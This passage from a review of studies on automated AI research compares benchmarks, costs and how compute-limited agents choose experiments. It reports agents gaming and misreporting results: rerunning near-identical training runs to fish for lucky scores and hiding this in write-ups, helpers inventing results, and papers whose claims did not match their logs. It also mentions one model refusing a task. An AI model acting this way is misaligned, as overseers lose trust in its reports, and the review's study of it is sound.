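The studies above do not separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at writing code, and most of them tested humans and agents under different conditions. Jaffe and Sherburn designed *TasteVal* to avoid both problems. A Researcher, either a person or the AI model under test, decides what to try and interprets the results. A separate agent, the Coder, writes the code and runs the experiments exactly as described. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it is not told whether it is working for a human or a model.

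The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, pretraining and fine-tuning language models, predicting human preferences, and defending models against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that the answers don't end up in models' training data, but they published one they did not use. In it, the Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens from a pool of 5 billion in nine languages to train the best possible model with 33.5 million parameters. By the usual formula, one training run takes 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about four minutes at the chip speed in the earlier examples. In practice it would take longer, because training such a small model uses the chip inefficiently.

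Each attempt gets 40 hours of compute on one H100. The Researcher sees its score on a validation set after every submission, but its final result comes from a hidden test set. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid the experts to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

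Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental taste as the experiment compute that the best expert needs to reach a score, divided by what the model needs to reach the same score. They call this ratio a compute multiplier, but it doesn't measure the training compute that an improvement saves. They also score the final result on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

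| Researcher | Experiment efficiency | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |

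Among the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 was clearly more efficient than the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's efficiency can vary by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one task, but its result hardly changed when Jaffe and Sherburn scored everyone on the other seven. The comparison is otherwise demanding, since it sets the model's average over six attempts per task against the best human attempt.

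An attempt by Opus 5.5 also cost less, averaging $282 compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPU time was about $100 in both cases, so nearly all of the difference was labour.

### Why efficiency rose faster than final scores

The efficiency of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no such acceleration. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, efficiency rose 2.7-fold while the final score rose by 13%.

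Both trends can hold because scores usually improve quickly at first and then level off. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 90 after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model whose score is always 11% higher reaches 100 after 20 hours, so it is twice as efficient, but its score after 40 hours is only 111. On a flatter curve, a smaller lead in score would look like a larger efficiency gain.

A company that wants expert-level work on many problems benefits from the full gain in efficiency. If it wants results that experts could not reach, the slower trend in final scores is probably more relevant. Forecasters who treat the three-month doubling as a general growth rate of research ability are therefore assuming more than the experiment measured.

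Longer thinking between experiments may help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. It then often predicted results and set rules for stopping a bad run. Its efficiency rose 1.38-fold at 53% higher cost, but the interval for the efficiency change, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement.

Separating the Researcher from the Coder did not seem to limit the models. Opus 4.8 was about as efficient doing both jobs (0.80) as it was with the roles separated (0.84), and doing both cost about half as much.

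### Hidden scores, new ideas and predictions

Real research problems seldom come with a fast, reliable score. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the validation data and the scoring method on four tasks. Efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so these figures understate how well the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

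Both models nearly always built their own tests when they had none. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to the likely contents of the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. Choosing a good proxy seems to be a separate skill, one at which Opus 5.0 was better.

In a further analysis, a language model with web access compared 540 of the submissions with the published literature to assess their originality. It classed most submissions from the less efficient runs as known recipes with new settings, and most from the more efficient runs as new combinations of known parts. Some submissions changed the structure of a known method, but the model classed no part of any submission as invented. It also found no inventions among about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs.

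None of the experts' submissions counted as an invention by this standard. Of those submissions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications. So the result doesn't show that humans have a creative ability that the models lack. Perhaps a budget of 40 GPU-hours and a visible score reward careful adaptation more than invention, whether the researcher is a human or a model. But the rapid progress on *TasteVal* has come without new kinds of method, so it doesn't show how quickly models will get better at finding them.

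Models can also save compute by predicting results instead of running every test. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the earlier results in the same run. They divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores. Always guessing that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.61, while noise in training and scoring makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed half of the gap between these two figures. On the current trend, models would close 90% of it by October 2030, much later than one might expect from the three-month doubling in efficiency.

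The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human attempts, the expert measured run-to-run noise in the first experiment and later ignored any smaller single-run improvement. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through. These habits did little harm on *TasteVal*, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with low-noise scoring that typically takes under ten minutes. They warn that the tasks may overstate ability at frontier research because of this choice and because everything runs on a single chip. With the 5-point noise of a small RL experiment, a Researcher who trusts single runs would waste far more of the budget.

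### Whether the improvements held elsewhere

The two Anthropic studies tested their results most extensively on new data and larger models. For all ten failures, the top method from Chen and colleagues beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In conversations where another AI model invented new situations to provoke the failure, the trained models did better in nearly every case. Using several benchmarks during the search seems to have mattered, since methods the agents developed on just one did not generalise.

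Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' methods from chat preferences and tested them on mathematics and programming, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the strong model's first guesses, which the method relied on, were much less accurate.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods, which had recovered 78% of the gap in a two-hour test, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they did not properly draw out the model's existing knowledge and that a better version might work.

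A later trial on a production model went better. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data and raised the alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The best set had about 2,400 examples. But the agent had used the same kind of automated audit to guide its search, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive RL on other tasks.

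Automated research on computer systems has a stronger record in production, as Google's use of AlphaEvolve showed, because a simulator or timer can measure something close to the real benefit. Neither *PostTrainBench* nor *TasteVal* tests whether an agent's method works on a larger model, so a company can't tell from their scores how much compute it would need to turn an agent's discovery into a better frontier model.

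People also chose the problem and built the scoring in each of these studies. *TasteVal* leaves out the choice of problem, and its agents run one experiment at a time, while companies run many in parallel. Some problems can't be studied with short experiments. Chen and colleagues point out that certain alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Their five agents tested about 160 methods in two days with half-hour training runs, but would have tested only five if each test had taken two days.

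## What automated researchers achieve on longer and more open-ended projects

Agents do much worse when they have to invent a method that beats a strong existing one, or answer a research question that no program can score. In these projects, each experiment often takes more compute, the work lasts longer, and the agent has to decide what would count as a good result. Reducing the compute per experiment would help with the first of these difficulties but might do little for the other two.

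### Inventing a method when the score is clear

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a machine-learning method as good as one that humans recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth $7,500 at $2.50 an hour, to develop a new technique that scored better than a strong baseline. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

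On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But it made training much slower, so Owen and Bye compared the scores at similar wall-clock times. With this adjustment, and without gains from outside the scope of the task, the figure was 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Epoch AI puts Fable 5's gain at 2%, which is not a useful improvement.

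Both agents inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns at all in its own. Both agents also wrote long explanations of mechanisms that contributed little. A company using these agents would have to check every improvement they reported, which would offset some of the labour they save.

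Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial version of SDPO, without crediting a source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but its result still fell short of the original. So the agents had trouble making a known method work, as well as thinking of a new one.

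The Athanor agents did much better with almost the same amount of compute. But they started from a model with no post-training and could combine known techniques, while the InnovationEval agents had to improve on a strong baseline with a new method. Athanor also used a newer model, so that requirement may explain only part of the difference.

InnovationEval is a demanding test because it uses SDPO, a published success, as the comparison, and many human projects of the same size presumably produce nothing as good. It has no control group of humans given 3,000 GPU-hours, and so far it covers only one method.

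Earlier agents also struggled to invent methods when the experiments were small. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five award-winning papers, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to beat the remaining baselines. Every task ran on one GPU for at most 24 hours and was scored automatically. An agent using GPT-5 beat the baselines in only 1 of 15 runs, though in a single run it also outperformed the human solution to one task. Its progress levelled off after about nine hours. GPT-5 is several generations old, and models have improved rapidly on *TasteVal* since, so current agents would probably do better.

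### Open questions that no program can score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. The papers' original authors graded the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading conference. One question was how chatbot personalities are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resemble its earlier data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for GPUs.

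The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing. The only technical fault people had to fix was a bug in the scaffolding. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detection paper 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, then dropped them too soon. In the personality project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the detection project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining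 time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

Weak tests make an agent likely to drop ideas that work. If each test has only a 20% chance of detecting a working idea, an agent that drops ideas after one negative result will discard 80% of the ones that work. Even six independent tests will all miss a working idea 26% of the time.

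The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers did not recommend acceptance in any of the 15 rounds of self-review, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues think more time or compute would have produced longer papers with the same faults. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and an extra 24 hours did not fix either paper.

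A rerun of the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffolding, had most of the same problems. Sol found a real dataset to test on, but it spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money before it began testing its best candidate on a larger scale.

Unlike the InnovationEval agents, these agents did not inflate their results. They dropped attractive claims that failed further tests, and the main agent caught five cases in which its helpers had invented or misreported results.

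Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Other researchers blame the scaffolding and think tighter controls would fix some of the failures, according to a Nature story that 虎嗅网 republished in Chinese as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied on InnovationEval, they may explain part of Fable 5's low score there.

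Newer models still have some of these weaknesses. *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tested in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of its own employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

### Whether more compute would have helped

Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave agents even more freedom in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026). Their system, ResearchArena, gives an agent a field of computer science and leaves it to choose a question, run the experiments and write a paper. Three agents each made three attempts per field across 13 fields, producing 117 papers at about $9 apiece. Attempts averaged 4 to 13 hours, depending on the agent, and the hardware included a single mid-range GPU.

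None of the papers reached the standard of a leading conference, although an AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, about the same as the 5.42 for human submissions to the ICLR conference. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points. Reported results did not match the logs in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's, but many of Codex's papers tested only one model on one small dataset.

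Zhang and colleagues then repeated the GPU projects with Codex on H100s, which are much faster than the original chip. Codex's average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and they concluded that compute was not the bottleneck. The paper describes the new hardware as one H100 in one place and eight in another, so it is unclear how much compute increased.

Codex did not write better papers when it had faster chips, but more compute might still help an agent that used it well. Codex's main fault was running too few experiments, and testing more models and datasets takes more compute. But the agent would first have to recognise that it needed more evidence. Kirgis and colleagues found the same problem in agents that had money left to spend.

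### Ten weeks on one problem

A longer project can stall even when it has a clear score. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent worked for ten weeks on an image-recognition Transformer. The design could use attention only between the features that the network calculates, not between parts of an image, so the usual recipes did not apply. The agent submitted about 150 jobs, one at a time, and used about 2,400 GPU-hours, worth $6,000. The median run took 2.5 hours and the longest took six days.

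The agent tested roughly 100 changes and turned a weak design into one that did well for its size on small image benchmarks. On ImageNet-1K, a much larger set of photographs, the design was usable but fell short of the best existing models. One early change accounted for about 80% of the gain on CIFAR-10, a small benchmark. Dozens of later changes brought little progress, until people gave the agent access to research papers and permission to make deeper changes to the code.

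Safdar and Saadeldin blame the plateau mainly on their own procedure. The agent kept a change if it improved the score and otherwise reverted it, as Karpathy's autoresearch does. Under this rule, the agent discards an idea that needs two changes if the first change alone lowers the score. The agent also became more cautious after bold ideas failed.

The project was less autonomous than its length suggests. When progress stalled, people told the agent to try structural changes, and later gave it five example directions, all of which it adapted. The project also had only one run and no human comparison. The plateau may be partly due to a lack of easy improvements, and the new instructions may have contributed as much to the recovery as the research papers did.

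### Separating cost, length and unclear goals

The table compares these projects with two of the successes described earlier.

| Study | Compute and time | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* | 40 GPU-hours, up to 5 days | Clear score | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |
| Athanor | 3,086 GPU-hours, 4 days | Clear score | Matched the official version of a small model |
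| ResearchGym | One GPU, up to 24 hours | Clear score, new method needed | Beat the baselines in 1 of 15 runs |
| InnovationEval | 3,000 GPU-hours | Clear score, new method needed | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Safdar and Saadeldin | 2,400 GPU-hours, 10 weeks | Clear score | Large early gain, then a plateau |
| ResearchArena | One GPU, 4 to 13 hours on average | Agent chooses the question | None of 117 papers good enough |
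| Kirgis and colleagues | Hundreds of GPU-hours, 6 days | Open question | Both papers rejected |

Automated researchers can fail even when experiments need little compute or time. The ResearchArena projects were small and short, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could have run more experiments than they did. One of those agents' main tests took about 7 GPU-hours per seed. Long projects don't always fail. The Athanor agents kept improving their model for four days.

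Unclear goals seem to matter more. The only direct test is the *TasteVal* experiment, where hiding the score roughly halved the models' efficiency, though the drop was not statistically significant. Agents also struggled on ResearchGym and InnovationEval when they needed a new method. Both had clear scores, so this is a separate difficulty.

The other comparisons are less reliable because the studies used different models and standards. Getting a paper into a leading conference is harder than beating a baseline, and ICLR accepts only about 32% of human submissions. None of the studies made each experiment more expensive while keeping the agent, the task and the number of experiments the same, and none varied project length over weeks while keeping other conditions equal. A better experiment would give one agent the same question with and without a score, and with fast and slow tests.

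### The gap to frontier pretraining

No public study seems to have tested an agent on pretraining research at frontier scale. Chen and colleagues let an agent work on a production model, Claude Sonnet 5, but the agent changed only the post-training data. InnovationEval's budget of 3,000 GPU-hours is too small for the pair of 10-billion-parameter confirmation runs described earlier, which take 16,700. The GPT-4.5 training run used about 60,000 times that budget, by the earlier estimate.

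An agent could not work the same way at that scale. If each of the 150 jobs in the architecture study had been one of those confirmation runs, the project would have used about 1.25 million GPU-hours and cost $3.1 million. Each run takes 33 hours on 256 chips, so running them one after another would have taken almost seven months. Repeating a run in the hope of a lucky score would waste $21,000 each time, and rejecting a good idea after a weak test would be more harmful because the agent could test so few ideas.

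### What AI companies report from inside

AI companies run large experiments, and their internal reports suggest that agents already do much of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, and was at least a collaborator on over 90%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). It did none of the work fully autonomously. Other reports say the share it led was below 1% in February.

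IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI development work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, then grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the degree of automation on a scale from 0 to 5 that Epoch AI had proposed. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise, and at level 5 no people are needed.

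Claude gathered the evidence about its own role, and another copy of Claude judged it. The 26% also depends on how Anthropic divides and weights its work, and leading a task is different from choosing which task is worth doing. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues would count as leading a lot of engineering even though both projects failed, so a high share of AI-led work is consistent with that study's results.

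Research speeds up less than this share might suggest. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also speeds up the rest, but Anthropic said in its August risk report that research was significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). People also have to supervise the agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and that human attention had become the bottleneck.

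Anthropic has also tested judgement more directly, by asking Claude to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The increase is evidence of progress, but a test of single decisions can't show whether an agent will abandon a failing approach after several days.

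OpenAI's best-known example of automated research is also mostly engineering. Given a short prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol found training configurations, selected GPUs and ran the script that post-trained a smaller model, Luna, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Running such a script saves labour but doesn't require a new method. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

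Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR had extensive access to Anthropic, but that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

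## Which ideas a compute-limited automated researcher would test

A company with more ideas than chips has to decide which ideas to test. If the ideas are independent and their gains add up, it should usually start with those that have the highest

return on a test = probability of success × gain ÷ cost of the test

The company can count the cost in dollars or in GPU-hours, depending on which it will run out of first. An idea can rank high on one measure and low on the other, so cheap AI labour may change which ideas are worth testing.

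### Two ideas compared

Suppose a company is considering two ideas for reducing the compute a training run needs. Labour costs $119 an hour, close to the $1,000 a day used in earlier examples, and a GPU-hour costs $2.50.

| | Idea A | Idea B |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 10 GPU-hours | 10,000 GPU-hours |
| Labour | 40 hours | 200 hours |
| Chance of success | 2% | 10% |
| Gain if it works | 0.5% | 30% |
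| Expected gain | 0.01% | 3% |
| Total cost | $4,785 | $48,800 |
| Expected gain per $1,000 | 0.002% | 0.06% |
| Expected gain per 1,000 GPU-hours | 1% | 0.3% |

Idea B has 300 times the expected gain of idea A. When human labour is included, B costs about 10 times as much as A, so it yields about 29 times as much gain per dollar. If labour is free, the only cost is compute. B uses 1,000 times as many GPU-hours as A, so A yields about 3.3 times as much gain per GPU-hour.

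The ranking changes because labour makes up most of the cost of small experiments. It accounts for more than 99% of A's cost but only 49% of B's, so making labour free cuts A's cost 191-fold and B's roughly in half.

### How far the result depends on the numbers

A yields more per dollar than B only if labour costs less than about $1.48 an hour. At $10 an hour, B yields 4.7 times as much per dollar as A. Each Athanor agent cost about $2.60 per hour of the campaign, and at that price B would still yield 1.5 times as much. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, since the Athanor agents spent most of their time waiting but may have worked faster than people when they were active. With current agents, either A or B could therefore yield more per dollar.

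A shortage of chips also favours A. If a company can't rent more GPUs and would get $10 of value from each GPU-hour elsewhere, it should count each GPU-hour as costing $10. The two ideas are then equal when labour costs $5.93 an hour, well above what the Athanor agents cost.

The free-labour result is sensitive to the assumed numbers. The two ideas would be equal if B's chance of success rose from 10% to 33%, if its test shrank to 3,000 GPU-hours, or if A's chance fell to 0.6%. Researchers can seldom estimate the odds of an untried idea that precisely. The result with human labour is much less sensitive, because B's chance would have to fall from 10% to 0.34% for the two to be equal.

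The example also assumes that 10 GPU-hours are enough to detect a 0.5% gain, which wouldn't be true for a pretraining change. With the scaling exponent and noise used earlier, a 0.5% saving lowers the loss by about 0.00075, and detecting it takes about 1,800 seeds per version. Even at one GPU-hour per run, testing both versions would take 3,600 GPU-hours, and idea A's return would be about a hundredth of idea B's. Idea A is more realistic as an exact speedup of the training code, which an engineer can time repeatedly in a few minutes.

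On a final run of 11 million GPU-hours, idea B would save an expected 330,000 GPU-hours and takes 10,000 to test. Idea A would save an expected 1,100 and takes 10 to test. Both tests are worth running, so a company with only enough research compute for one should consider moving compute from the final run to research.

The simple ratio can also mislead when the company can use only one of the ideas, as when it chooses an optimizer. Economists call this kind of search the Pandora's box problem. Each box costs something to open and contains an unknown prize, and the searcher keeps only the best prize. The best strategy is to open boxes in order of an index, which for an all-or-nothing prize is

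index = prize − cost ÷ probability of success

On the 11-million-GPU-hour run, idea A has a prize of 55,000 GPU-hours and an index of 54,500, while idea B has a prize of 3.3 million and an index of 3.2 million. B has the higher index, so the company should test it first, even if labour is free. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) applies this rule to automated search, with promising results on problems where some experiments require more resources than others.

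### When a preference for cheap tests becomes a bias

In the example, idea A is a sensible choice for an agent with free labour. Streetlight bias means choosing easy tests more often than their expected value justifies. The name comes from a joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he lost them somewhere else. Sensible choices and streetlight bias both produce many small tests and few large ones, so a list of the agent's experiments isn't enough to tell them apart. Someone also has to estimate what the rejected tests were worth.

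The best evidence of such a bias is Du and Chung's *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026). They gave groups of six agents the main questions of three recent machine-learning papers and counted how many of the papers' findings the agents rediscovered. One question was how a type of neural network represents time. The agents often worked on improving the network's memory, which had a clear score, and rarely explained how the network forgets. They rediscovered 42% of that paper's findings, compared with 70% and 76% for the other two papers.

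Du and Chung also asked an author of one of the papers to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings. The author gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they concerned minor details. Chung co-wrote the same paper, so the ratings were not independent.

In these experiments the agents favoured questions that were easy to make progress on, not necessarily those that needed the least compute. No published study seems to have offered agents a choice between small and large tests of known value, so nobody has measured the streetlight bias that matters most here, a preference for small tests even when large ones would be more valuable.

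### Where a bias could come from

Rewards for visible progress are the best-documented cause of automated researchers favoring small changes. Safdar and Saadeldin found that their architecture agent usually proposed changes close to its latest success and never tried several directions listed in its instructions. Near the end, the agent wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another small change. Only changes that raised the score were kept, which encouraged small steps. But the agent also stayed cautious after failures when the rules allowed another bold attempt, and Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this to the model itself.

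Agents may also ignore what they could learn from a larger run. Three of the same agent's training settings had the opposite effect when the agent moved to a larger network and a harder dataset. For example, mixing pairs of training images lowered accuracy by 0.68 points in the small network but raised it by 0.77 in the larger one. The agent had carried over its old settings and rechecked them only after people told it to. This is evidence that an agent can overlook the need to retest, but not that agents generally undervalue large runs.

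Such lessons would have to be valuable to change the ranking in the example. With free labour, the 10,000 GPU-hours for idea B could instead run 1,000 tests like A, with a total expected gain of 10%. B's own expected gain is 3%, so the lessons would have to be worth another 7 percentage points to match that. One large run might be worth that much if it showed that a whole group of small-scale results was wrong.

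Developers train agents largely on tasks that a program can score quickly, because long tasks are slow and expensive to use in RL. This might teach agents to prefer experiments with quick results, but that is still conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents, some on short tasks and others on long ones, and compare the research they choose.

Agents can misallocate experiments in other ways. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five language models a fixed number of noisy measurements in a simulated laboratory. Three spent most of their measurements retesting candidates, while another trusted single readings too much on one of the test problems. A company that corrects all agents for the same bias could make some of them worse.

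### Why cheap labour may still lead to large experiments

The company in the example needs 300 ideas like A to match the expected gain from one B, but small ideas run out. In the first phase of Safdar and Saadeldin's project, four of the first six changes helped, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Only a fifth of the last 29 changes in that phase helped, by an average of 0.17 points, so the average return per test had fallen about a hundredfold. In the free-labour example, a fall of slightly more than threefold is enough to put idea B ahead.

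Agents can also put labour into designing a large test so that it needs less compute on average. Suppose an agent develops a 500-GPU-hour pilot for idea B that passes 90% of the ideas that work and 20% of those that don't. The company then runs the full test only 27% of the time. Average compute falls from 10,000 GPU-hours to 3,200, while the expected gain falls only from 3% to 2.7%. B's return per GPU-hour nearly triples and comes within about 16% of A's. This works only if the benefit shows up in the pilot, which it may not for an idea that helps only large models.

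Better prediction has a similar effect. An agent that correctly predicts that B will fail can skip it and save $25,000 of compute, compared with $25 for A. As long as thinking costs something, it makes sense to do more of it before large runs. The models in *TasteVal* are improving at predicting results, though much more slowly than at choosing experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists other ways to save compute with abundant labour, including stopping experiments early and making every part of the software more efficient. If more efficient training halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that capability. AI developers may also have several routes to better systems, such as scaffolding and better data, and can choose the one that needs the fewest large experiments.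 That could give them good reason to run many small tests.

### The slow corporations thought experiment

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much a change in labour matters when total compute stays the same. They imagine three companies, each with 10 million H100-years of compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
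| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix after rapid hiring | Level of the world's best 100 |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. If losing labour slows research that much, they argue, gaining labour should speed it up by a similar amount. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

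AutomatedCorp's choices would be very different, as the last row of the table shows. Testing Idea B would use one researcher's entire share of the chips for 14 months, as the researcher experiences time, but require only five weeks of work. The researchers would have plenty of time to plan each large test, and could pool their chips to run it sooner.

Greenblatt and Lifland consider the objection that companies may already have balanced their spending on labour and compute. Taking labour away could then do more harm than adding it would do good, just as a farm suffers from losing most of its water but gains little from a hundred times as much. They doubt that this matters much, because the compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless for lack of labour. They also accept that researchers might eventually choose experiments so well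 that further improvement would hardly help, but see no particular reason to think people are near that limit.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replied that the scarce resource may be experiments close in size to the largest training runs, rather than total compute. Total compute has grown enormously, but the largest runs have grown too, so the number of such experiments has grown less. The commenter doubted that researchers could have developed tool use or reasoning models through any number of experiments on models as small as GPT-2, since those models may be too weak to show any effect.

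One response in the same discussion was that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model. If it planned a run of 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁸, a test at 1% of full size would take about 110,000 GPU-hours instead of 110 million. The final model would have a thousandth of the training compute, a loss equivalent to slightly more than four years of algorithmic progress, according to the response. The commenter agreed that this could be worthwhile if research went much faster at the smaller scale.

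This seems like a good answer for companies that can accept a smaller model at first, but it doesn't help with ideas that work only at the larger scale. SlowCorp may also look worse than it should, because today's research methods suit today's ratio of researchers to chips. A company with far more chips per researcher from the start would have automated much more of its testing. The thought experiment is useful for checking whether someone's beliefs about labour are consistent, but it can't show how large the speedup would be.

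### How agents divided a budget in RSIGym

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) let six agents decide how to spend a fixed budget on improving an AI system. Each agent started with the same pretrained model and very simple scaffolding, and could change the training data, the training settings and the scaffolding. It had $500 for each of five benchmarks, which covered software repair, command-line tasks, mathematics, science questions and office-style tasks. The budget paid for training, running the target model and generating data, but not for the agent's own reasoning, so the agents were in much the same position as the company with free labour.

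The score in the table is the average share of the gap to a perfect result that the agent closed.

| Agent | Spent, out of $2,500 | Share of budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $1,910 | 76% | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,084 | 83% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,096 | 44% | 0.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,343 | 54% | 0.41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $862 | 34% | 0.33 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $162 | 6.5% | 0.21 |

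The two agents that spent the least also scored the lowest. GPT-6 Sol submitted two of its five systems without completing any tests of them. The three GPT agents started training after a median of 11 minutes, compared with 29 for the others, and always stopped by choice. Meng and colleagues suggest that these agents missed improvements that a longer search would have found. Among the top four agents, however, those that spent more did not reliably score higher.

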